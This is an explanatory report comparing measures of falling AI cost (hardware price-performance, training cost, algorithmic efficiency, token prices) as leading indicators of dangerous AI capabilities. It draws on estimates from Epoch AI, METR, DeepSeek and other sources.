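# Which measure of falling AI cost best predicts dangerous capability

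## Cost measures, dangerous capabilities and how they connect

The cost of artificial intelligence (AI) is the money that developers spend to build models and that users spend to run them. Developers build a model by training it. During training, computers adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it does well at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. Running the trained model is called inference. Training and inference both require huge amounts of computation, or compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step.

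Some of these costs fall quickly while others rise. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Over roughly the same years, the cost of training the largest models rose. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on rented computation to train GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

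Both trends bear on dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause severe harm if people misuse or lose control of them. Examples include finding and exploiting software flaws and helping to make a biological weapon. Rising budgets may produce a model with a dangerous ability that no earlier model had. Falling costs then make that ability available to more people. A cost measure that gave early and reliable warning of either event would be a leading indicator, and there are four obvious candidates.

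### From dollars to completed tasks

FLOP per dollar is how much computation a dollar buys, which depends on chips and their prices. Training cost is what a developer spends on the computation that builds one model. Figures that also include salaries, experiments and failed runs can be much larger. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of ability, and it improves with better methods and data. Price per token is what a provider charges users for a small unit of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one.

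The four measures describe different parts of one process. Developers spend money on computation, measured in FLOP, and combine it with methods and data to make a model. A provider then charges for running the model, and enough runs finish a task, such as repairing a piece of software. Training cost is the total spent on making the model, and FLOP per dollar is how much computation each dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency is how capable a model developers can get from a given amount of computation, and price per token is what the provider charges to run it. Because each measure covers only part of the process, one can change while the others stay the same. For example, chips can get cheaper without any model improving if developers keep the savings instead of buying more computation.

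Two formulas connect the pieces. The first is about matching something that already exists:

> Cost to reach a fixed ability = FLOP needed ÷ FLOP per dollar

Suppose that each year better methods cut the FLOP needed by a factor of 3 and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation. The cost then falls 4.5-fold a year. Past rates can serve as a rough check. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of chip price-performance about every two years and a halving of the compute for ImageNet classification every nine months. Together those rates imply that cost falls about 3.6x a year, or 160x over four years, compared with the observed 200x drop from $1,000 to $5. The cost of language models fell at a similar pace at first. Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2x a year.

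The second formula is about the best model anyone can build:

> Effective compute at the frontier = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Training compute, the total FLOP used to train a model, is spending times FLOP per dollar. Effective compute is training compute times the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. If methods have become three times as efficient since then, a run of 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

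Current rates for spending and chips come from *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The usual rate for algorithms, about 3x a year, comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues.

| Term | Growth per year | Period behind the figure | Share of growth on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training runs | 3.5x | No starting year given | about 45% |
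| FLOP per dollar | 1.49x | Since 2023 | about 15% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3x | 2012–2023 | about 40% |
| Effective compute | roughly 15x | Mixed | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the three factors multiply, and logarithms turn a product into a sum. The natural logarithm of 3.5 is 1.25, that of 1.49 is 0.40 and that of 3 is 1.10. They add up to 2.75. Spending accounts for 1.25 of that, or a little under half.

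The 15x is an illustration, because its parts cover different periods and no one has measured it over a single one. Some parts are better supported than others. Multiplying growth in spending by growth in FLOP per dollar gives 5.2x a year, close to Epoch AI's figure of 5x for growth in training compute since 2020. Josh You's November 2026 estimates, listed in Epoch AI's *Publications*, also show rapid growth, with total compute spending rising 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, though those totals cover far more than single training runs.

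The algorithmic term is the least certain. Ho and colleagues fitted their trend to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* dataset of 231 models, and it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that the rate is 10x a year when later training stages are included, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Over that interval, the formula gives effective compute growth of 10x to 260x a year, with algorithms accounting for 30% to 70% of the growth. The formula also treats the three factors as independent, but they may not be, because some improvements in method help more in larger training runs.

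*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) fell by a factor of around 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. This is the price of running a model, so it belongs in neither formula, but it determines who can afford to use a model once someone else has paid to train it.

### Access and performance

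Cheaper compute and better methods have two effects at once. The access effect is that reaching a given performance takes less money, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given sum of money buys higher performance, so the actors who were already ahead get further. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) first described these effects for training data, and Pilz and colleagues extended them to compute.

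The model uses two functions, both of which rise over time. H converts an investment of *i* dollars into a compute budget, and A converts that budget into performance, so performance equals A(H(*i*)). On a graph of performance against investment, the curve shifts left over time, so a given level of performance requires less investment. This is the access effect. The same shift means that a given investment yields more performance, which is the performance effect.

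Pilz and colleagues then follow three kinds of actor: a large investor pushing the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small research group. A hypothetical "Capability X" appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. The large investor reaches it first, the company later and the individual last. By the time the company reaches it, the large investor has developed newer capabilities, which may be more dangerous.

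Suppose, for illustration, that Capability X first appears in a model that cost $1 billion to train, and that the cost of matching it falls 4.5x a year. A company with $50 million could match it after about two years, and a group with $1 million after about four and a half. The wait is the logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the cost falls each year. If methods improve 10x a year instead of 3x, the waits shrink to a little over one year and about two and a half. If the original developer's spending keeps growing 3.5x a year, its effective compute after two years is more than 200 times what it started with, even with methods improving only 3x a year.

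The two effects therefore need different indicators. Effective compute at the frontier is the better one for estimating when an ability will first exist. Spending accounts for the largest part of its growth and FLOP per dollar for about 15%, so FLOP per dollar alone should be a weak guide to that date. The estimate of when many people can afford the ability doesn't depend on frontier spending, but on how fast the FLOP needed and the price of a FLOP fall.

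Algorithmic efficiency appears in both formulas, but its value may differ between them. Frontier progress improves the best model, while catch-up progress lowers the cost of matching what the best model could already do. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts catch-up progress at 16x to 60x a year for models of 2023 to 2025, far above the 3x in the table.

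Pilz and colleagues simplified their model by assuming that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. None of these assumptions holds. Leaders raise their budgets faster than anyone else and keep their best methods secret, which widens their lead. Their lead narrows when a task has a performance ceiling. For example, classifiers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute gives a leader no advantage on that task.

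The assumption about access matters most for misuse. If a developer sells use of its model over the internet, the price per token determines who can afford the capability, and the developer can still refuse customers. If it instead publishes the trained parameters, anyone can download and run the open-weight model without waiting for training to get cheaper, and the developer cannot undo the release.

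### From performance to danger

Pilz and colleagues separate a model's performance from its capabilities. Performance is a number measured in training, such as the error in predicting text, while capabilities are the real-world problems a model can solve. Performance rises smoothly with effective compute, but a capability can appear abruptly, which makes any cost measure a less reliable predictor of dangerous abilities. Someone could forecast effective compute perfectly and still not know at what level a model becomes able to break into a company's network.

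Forecasts therefore need to predict both when a dangerous capability first exists and when many people can afford it. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between these dates the critical period and argue that the success of any defence depends on the length of this period. They expect the largest spenders to encounter most dangerous capabilities first, with biology as the likely exception. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of GPT-3's total, and similar tools could help someone make a biological weapon.

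Records of dangerous abilities are patchy, so much of the evidence about cost measures uses general scales of ability. One such scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI derives from 41 benchmarks using a statistical method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. A model earns a higher score by doing well on harder benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September 2026, at 166.

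An AI agent's time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals on the tasks, fits a curve of each agent's success against the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

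A two-hour time horizon describes how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long it works. It does not mean the agent can do everything a person does in two hours, since the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. In May 2026 METR began warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue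 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The ECI has a similar weakness, because the size of a point depends on the statistical model. A close match between a cost measure and either scale is evidence about general ability, and whether the measure also tracks hacking or biological risk needs separate evidence.

### Four tests of an indicator

**Lead time** is the time between a change in a measure and the event the measure is meant to predict. It has to be longer than a government or company needs to act. Testing a model directly gives almost no lead time, because the model must already exist and METR needs at least one to two weeks for each time-horizon evaluation. Cost measures are appealing because developers commit money and chips well before a model is ready.

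**Accuracy out of sample** means accuracy on models that the forecaster did not use to fit the trend. Fitting past data is easy because spending, compute and scores have all risen together. The top ECI score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came out in September 2024. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year, so a forecast that extended their trend would have predicted less than half the actual rise. Sparse data also make trends unreliable. Ho describes trend lines through a handful of models that imply algorithmic gains of 30,000x a year.

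**Availability before training** matters because a developer can't change its training plan once the model is finished. A developer knows its budget and chip prices in advance, so it can calculate the training compute. It can measure a new model's algorithmic efficiency only after training and scoring it, although small trial runs may give an estimate. Price per token is available even later, when the provider puts the model on sale.

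**Resistance to gaming** is how well a measure holds up once people have a reason to manipulate it. Developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks without a matching gain in real use, which makes every measure that relies on benchmark scores overstate progress. A provider can cut its price per token to win customers. Training compute is harder to fake, but developers can get around it through distillation, which means training a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT for 3% of the compute. A developer who uses distillation can stay far below a legal limit on training compute and still get nearly the same abilities.

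## Hardware price: FLOP per dollar

Developers train and run most AI models on specialised chips, mainly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Epoch AI tracks the speed and price of 24 AI chips from six companies in a quarterly series that runs from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025.

### How Epoch AI calculates it

The calculation begins with total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so counting bits puts them on a common scale. For each quarter, Epoch AI multiplies every chip's TPP by the number of units sold, adds up the results and divides by what buyers paid:

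> Performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

It then uses the consumer price index to convert all prices to late-2025 dollars. Chips that sell in large numbers count for more in the average, so the series reflects what buyers bought rather than the best deal available. Google's TPU v6e offers 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, while the average for chips sold at the end of 2025 was about 1.4 × 10^12.

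Nvidia's H100, its main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, cost about $26,000 in 2025 and delivered roughly 6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar. The GB300, from the Blackwell generation that replaced the H100, delivered 2.33 times as much per dollar. With $1 million, a buyer could get 38 H100s with a combined 6 × 10^17 bit-operations per second, or GB300s with a combined 1.4 × 10^18.

These figures are speeds, so converting them to FLOP per dollar requires assuming how long a chip runs. An H100 running at full speed on 16-bit numbers for four years would do about 5 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar of its price. Six years would give 50% more.

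### A flat year and a half, then a surge

Epoch AI fit an exponential curve to the 12 quarters and found that performance per dollar grew 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), or doubled every 1.7 years, but hardly any quarter grew at that rate. The averages below come from applying the formula to Epoch AI's chip table.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Blackwell share of spending |
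|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Until mid-2024, average FLOP per dollar grew about 6% a year because buyers were mostly adding more H100s. It then roughly doubled each year as they switched to Blackwell. In the last quarter of 2025, with the switch nearly over, it rose only 2% or 3%, so the next surge probably has to wait for another generation of chips.

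The 49% annual growth rate also depends on fitting a curve to all 12 quarters. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a rise of about 2.5-fold, or 40% a year. The fitted curve is steeper because most of the rise came in the middle quarters.

Older estimates are mostly a little lower. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) gives a doubling time of 2.5 years, or growth of 32% a year, taken from a 2022 study by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu. The two-year doubling that Pilz and colleagues cite is 41% a year. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the historical fall in the price of compute at around 30% a year, which is a gain of about 43% in compute per dollar (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43).

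Epoch AI's interval includes the 41% and 43% rates but not the 32%. Part of the gap is due to timing, since a 2022 study could not include Blackwell. Part is due to method, since weighting by sales produces a surge when buyers all switch at once, while a trend through chip releases counts each model once. Adjusting for inflation also raises Epoch AI's rate from 45% to about 49%. The faster rate may not be a passing surge, at least for Nvidia's top chips. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times what Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance. That is a 37-fold gain per dollar over nine years, or also about 49% a year.

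### What the figure leaves out

TPP is a peak speed from a specification sheet, and real programs run slower. How much slower depends on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, how fast chips in a cluster can exchange results, and how good the software is. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture capital firm Wing, compares chips with the same peak speed and finds that actual output differed by 1.9x when bandwidth changed and by up to 19x when software changed. Epoch AI's series cannot capture these differences. For example, Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but better memory, and the series combines the two and uses the H100's specifications for both.

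The gap between peak and achieved speed can be very large for inference. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimates that Blackwell chips generate up to 30 times as many tokens per second on frontier workloads as the previous generation did a year earlier. Software improvements account for some of that increase. Even so, someone who looked only at the 2.33 in Epoch AI's table would badly underestimate how much cheaper running a model had become.

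The prices are also measured inconsistently. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes a large profit margin, but counts Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. This is why Amazon's Trainium2 scores 4.38 and Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 on a scale where the H100 is 1. An outside buyer would not get those prices. Without these two chips, the average for late 2025 falls from 2.32 to about 2.18, so the distortion is modest for now, but it would grow if more spending moved to in-house chips.

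The price also covers only the chip, not the server around it. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* puts the median asking price of a new eight-GPU H100 server at $40,555 per GPU, over 50% more than Epoch AI's $26,000. A small buyer may pay more even for the chip alone. IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025) cites a dealer's quotes of $27,000 to $40,000 and notes that Nvidia publishes no list prices for its data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI's prices are modelled averages based on media reports and analysts' estimates, and it warns that the uncertainty is often significant.

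Export rules also distort the average. Nvidia made the H20, a weakened chip, for sale in China under US export limits, and it delivers only 0.32 times the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for about a tenth of all spending in the first quarter of 2025, and without it that quarter's average would have been 9% higher. By the end of the year it had disappeared from the sales data, so a small part of the average's rise during 2025 came from trade policy rather than better chips. The world average also does not reflect what buyers in China pay. IntuitionLabs cites a Financial Times report that the black-market price of Nvidia's restricted chips in China more than doubled in the first half of 2026.

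### Rental prices in 2026

Many developers rent chips by the hour from large cloud companies or from "neoclouds", smaller firms that specialise in GPUs. Most observers expected H100 rental prices to fall steeply once Blackwell arrived, since the newer chips offer much cheaper compute.

According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years before, so their FLOP per dollar had not improved.

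SemiAnalysis points to both demand and supply. Demand rose with the spread of open-weight models, image and video generation, and AI agents, which work through long tasks and use far more tokens than a chat does. Meanwhile, contract prices for two common kinds of memory chip were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of parts, and some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new clusters, which kept supply off the market as demand rose.

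Rents stayed high into the autumn. In September the neocloud Nebius announced its second price rise in three months, according to KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. On October 10 an index from the data firm Silicon Data, cited by IntuitionLabs, stood at $2.82 an hour for the H100 and $6.71 for the B300, a Blackwell chip. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in late November, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its Blackwell rents by almost 30%.

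The spring's price rise reduced FLOP per dollar. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s needs about 28 million GPU-hours at peak speed with 16-bit numbers. Those hours cost $47 million in October 2025 and $65 million in March 2026. A real run would cost more, since no chip works at its peak throughout. Because prices change, a legal threshold set in dollars could treat the same run differently in the two months.

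Measured by rental prices, FLOP per dollar fell by more than a quarter in five months, but models did not get worse. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026 and, two months later, Mythos, whose hacking abilities Todd calls dramatic. Anyone relying on cheaper compute as the warning sign would not have anticipated those abilities.

Causation may even run from capability to price. Todd argues that as AI improves, the price of compute should move towards the value of the work it can do. He guesses that a truly human-level AI worker could push the price towards US white-collar wages, about $50 an hour, when an H100 rented for around $2 an hour and could run about ten workers of GPT-5's ability. On this view, rising rents are a sign of more capable models. But that holds only if demand is raising rents, and in early 2026 scarce memory was plainly part of the cause. The November fall is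 also hard to interpret, because a glut of chips lowers rents whatever models can do.

Rising rents also affect smaller customers more than the largest AI labs. SemiAnalysis describes those labs locking in huge clusters for four or five years, which shields them from a sudden rise. Smaller customers use the one-year market, so a shortage mainly delays the date when many people can afford an ability. Suppose rents rise 40% in a year when compute per dollar would normally have grown 1.5x. Compute then costs 2.1 times what it otherwise would have. If the cost of matching a model normally falls 4.5x a year, the shortage sets a small group back by about six months.

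Users who only buy access to a finished model may not notice a shortage. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that GPU rents and token prices moved in opposite directions during 2026.

### How it does on the four tests

Hardware prices should give plenty of lead time, since Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, but slow reporting removes much of it. In November 2026 the price-performance series still ended with 2025 because sales estimates for later quarters were incomplete. Rental data arrive sooner, but SemiAnalysis warns that publicly posted rents often lag the contract market.

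Past trends have predicted later values poorly. Extending the 6% trend from mid-2024 gives an average of about 1.07 at the end of 2025, less than half the actual 2.32. Extending Todd's historical 30% annual fall in rents from October 2025 gives $1.47 an hour for March 2026, when the actual price was $2.35.

Predicting capability from hardware prices is even harder. Top ECI scores began rising faster in September 2024, close to when performance per dollar began rising sharply, but the dates don't support a link. Blackwell chips first appear in the sales data in the last quarter of 2024, after the first reasoning models had come out, so those models could hardly have been trained on them.

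On availability before training, the measure does very well, since even outsiders can estimate chip prices and speeds before a run begins.

FLOP per dollar is also hard to manipulate, because specification sheets are public and a developer gains little by misstating what a chip costs. The main reason for caution is that chipmakers will redesign a product to fit under a legal limit on performance, as Nvidia did with the H20.

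The larger weakness is that hardware explains only about 15% of growth in effective compute at the frontier. Hardware matters more for the cost of matching an existing model, where a 1.5x annual gain in hardware, alongside a 3x gain in methods, accounts for 27% of the fall in cost on a log scale. That share drops to 9% if catch-up progress in methods is as fast as MIRI's upper estimate of 60x a year.

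## Training cost: rising for the largest models, falling for copies

"Training cost" can mean the cost of training the most expensive model to date, or the cost of reproducing an earlier result today. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest training runs grows 3.5x a year. The cost of reproducing an earlier result fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 4.5 a year in the cases below.

### Estimating the cost of a run

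Few developers publish what they spent, so outsiders usually work backwards from the amount of computation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

> Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. The part in brackets is the work one chip does in an hour, so dividing by it gives the number of GPU-hours. For pretraining, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25% and $2, a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100-class chips takes about 112 million GPU-hours and costs $225 million. Across the full range of their assumptions, the cost runs from $120 million to $560 million.

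The FLOP count is often uncertain too. Even entries labeled "Confident" in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* may be wrong by a factor of 3, and "Likely" entries by a factor of 10. If frontier costs grow 3.5x a year, a threefold error equals almost eleven months of growth.

Rental prices suit a developer that rents its chips. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, also estimated the cost for a developer that owns them. Because chips remain useful after a training run, this method counts only the value they lose during the run, plus electricity. They assume that chips lose about 28% of their value a year as better ones appear. A new GPU that costs $50,000, including its share of the server and network, would then add about $1.84 in lost value to the cost of each hour of training.

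Estimates of GPT-4's training cost depend heavily on the method used. All the estimates below come from Cottier and colleagues except the figure from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which Fortune (2024) reported.

| What the figure covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Lost chip value and electricity, final run only | $40 million |
| Lost chip value, experiments and final run | $90 million |
| Altman's figure, contents unstated | "more than" $100 million |
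| Buying the training hardware outright | $800 million |

None of the three estimates from Cottier and colleagues includes staff costs. Across four models they studied in detail, pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of development cost, and hardware made up 47% to 64%. If hardware's share for GPT-4 was also between 47% and 64%, its $90 million hardware cost implies a total of $140 million to $190 million. That total excludes the data-centre buildings and the cost of acquiring training data.

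### Experiments, failed runs and borrowed knowledge

Before a final run, developers also use compute to test ideas on smaller models, generate artificial training data and make attempts that they abandon. Cottier and colleagues assumed that this work raised the total compute cost to 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. More recent evidence suggests a higher multiple. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai. These shares imply that total spending was about four to ten times the cost of the final runs.

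Some of that money paid for research that will benefit later models, so multiplying every training bill by ten would be wrong. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the gap in FLOP is probably smaller than the gap in dollars.

A company that follows the leaders can skip many of the experiments, because it can learn what works from publications, rumours and the leaders' products. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% when its Hailuo video models are excluded. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

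A follower may also learn from a stronger model through distillation, in which case its accounts include what it paid for access to that model but not what the model cost to develop. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot, two other Chinese developers.

### The largest runs, up to 2026

Cottier and colleagues tracked 41 models, each among the ten largest by compute when it came out. The cost of the final training run grew 2.4x a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. Using cloud rental prices doubled the typical cost estimate but barely changed the growth rate, at 2.5x a year. Excluding models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost is harder to estimate, raised growth to about 3x a year, closer to Epoch AI's current figure of 3.5x.

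If training costs grew 2.4x a year from GPT-4's $40 million, a run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. Fortune reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2023 that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that a $10 billion model might exist by 2025.

Public estimates of training cost have grown more slowly than any of these forecasts. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database to show that the cost of the most expensive known run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, to about $400 million in 2023 dollars. That is growth of only 2x a year. At 3.5x a year, the most expensive run would have cost about $2.6 billion.

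Secrecy probably explains part of the gap. Epoch AI still lists the training run for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The accounting method also matters. Renting chips for a run of that size would cost about $1.1 billion at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, so the first billion-dollar run may already have happened at rental prices.

Developers can also spend more without making the final training run bigger. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A measure that tracked only the largest run would have shown a decline. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

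For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. That works out to $130 million using the low ends and $1.2 billion using the high ends. If Epoch AI was right about GPT-6, the model probably cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

Company totals for 2026 are easier to find than the cost of any one model. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, against $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Both totals include the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training alone in 2025. If a tenth of that went to final runs, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, the final runs for all of Anthropic's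 released models cost about $400 million in total.

Developers of open-weight models have spent far less. Denain and Wu's shares imply that MiniMax spent about $32 million on the final training runs of all the models it released in 2025, and that Z.ai spent about $27 million on those it released in the year to September 2025.

Some later stages of training are now cheap enough for hobbyists. *PocketRL* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on a single RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, using reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers. Someone still has to pay to pretrain the model first. Even for small open projects, the costs are partly guesswork. When a developer had not disclosed a dollar total, *PocketRL* multiplied the number of chips by the hours used and by rental rates from November 2026, and for one model it had to use another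 model's running time.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million and $294,000

DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight language model, in late December 2024. Its training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same peak speed but slower links between chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.6 million.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it built on V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company used 512 H800 GPUs for 198 hours to train a preliminary version called R1-Zero, and the same chips for about 80 hours to train R1. Preparing data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

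Both figures are estimates of the cost of renting chips for the official runs. DeepSeek said the V3 figure excluded earlier research and experiments, a caveat that Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes in response to the public's misreading of the figure. The R1 figure excludes tests on a smaller model of 30 billion parameters and the cost of V3, which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts at about $6 million.

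Many people nevertheless compared these numbers with much broader ones. CTV News reported that DeepSeek's January releases led investors around the world to sell technology shares because they feared cheaper models would threaten leaders such as Nvidia. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeated the claim that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, which would mean those models cost about $280 million each.

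A like-for-like comparison gives a smaller ratio. The same paper calls V3 a direct competitor to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates took between 1 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, that would cost $22 million to $112 million, or 4 to 20 times V3's cost. Anthropic told the software developer Simon Willison that another rival, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which is in the same range (Willison, 2025).

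A newcomer would also need more than $5.6 million. SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, about 25 times the 2,048 that trained V3. DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, an investment firm that also used them for trading. Buying 2,048 chips at the H100's 2025 price of $26,000 each would cost $53 million before servers and networking. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes that estimates of V3's cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. These estimates are compatible with $5.6 million if they cover hardware or research as well as the official run.

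If the ratio of DeepSeek's total spending to the cost of its final run matched that of the three companies Denain and Wu studied, developing V3 would have cost $25 million to $58 million in compute. Skill matters as well as money, and Interconnects estimates that only three to five other laboratories had carried out many of DeepSeek's engineering tricks well.

Even so, V3 shows that costs fell. In Cottier and colleagues' data, renting the chips to train a model would typically have cost about twice the amortised figure. If that was true of GPT-4, whose amortised cost was $40 million, the cost of training a model at least as good fell from about $80 million to $5.6 million in 21 months, or about 4.5x a year.

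### GPT-2 for $73

The fall is easier to measure over a longer period for GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI introduced in 2019. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. Karpathy's own project, nanochat, scored slightly higher on CORE, a combination of 22 tests, after 3.04 hours of training on a machine with eight H100s. At a rental price of about $24 an hour, the run cost $73. The cost therefore fell nearly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5x a year. The nanochat leaderboard later listed a run of 2.76 hours, which would cost $66 at the same rate.

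In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy bases the $43,000 starting figure on a Reddit thread and an online model card, so it is a reconstruction rather than a billed amount. The $73 figure excludes the trial runs that produced the recipe. Many of the improvements came from modded-nanogpt, another open project, at no cost to Karpathy.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) suggests a possible breakdown of the 600x into four factors. The yearly rates and shares below follow from those factors.

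| Source of the saving | Over seven years | Per year | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 1.29x | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x | 1.26x | 25% |
| Optimisation | 2.5x | 1.14x | 14% |
| Better data | 8x | 1.35x | 33% |
| Total | 600x | 2.5x | 100% |

Learning algorithms include the model's design and the procedure that adjusts its parameters. Optimisation means making the same calculations run faster on particular chips. Data is the largest item. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a much more carefully selected collection of educational material. Better data should especially help on CORE, which tests knowledge and reasoning rather than how well a model predicts text.

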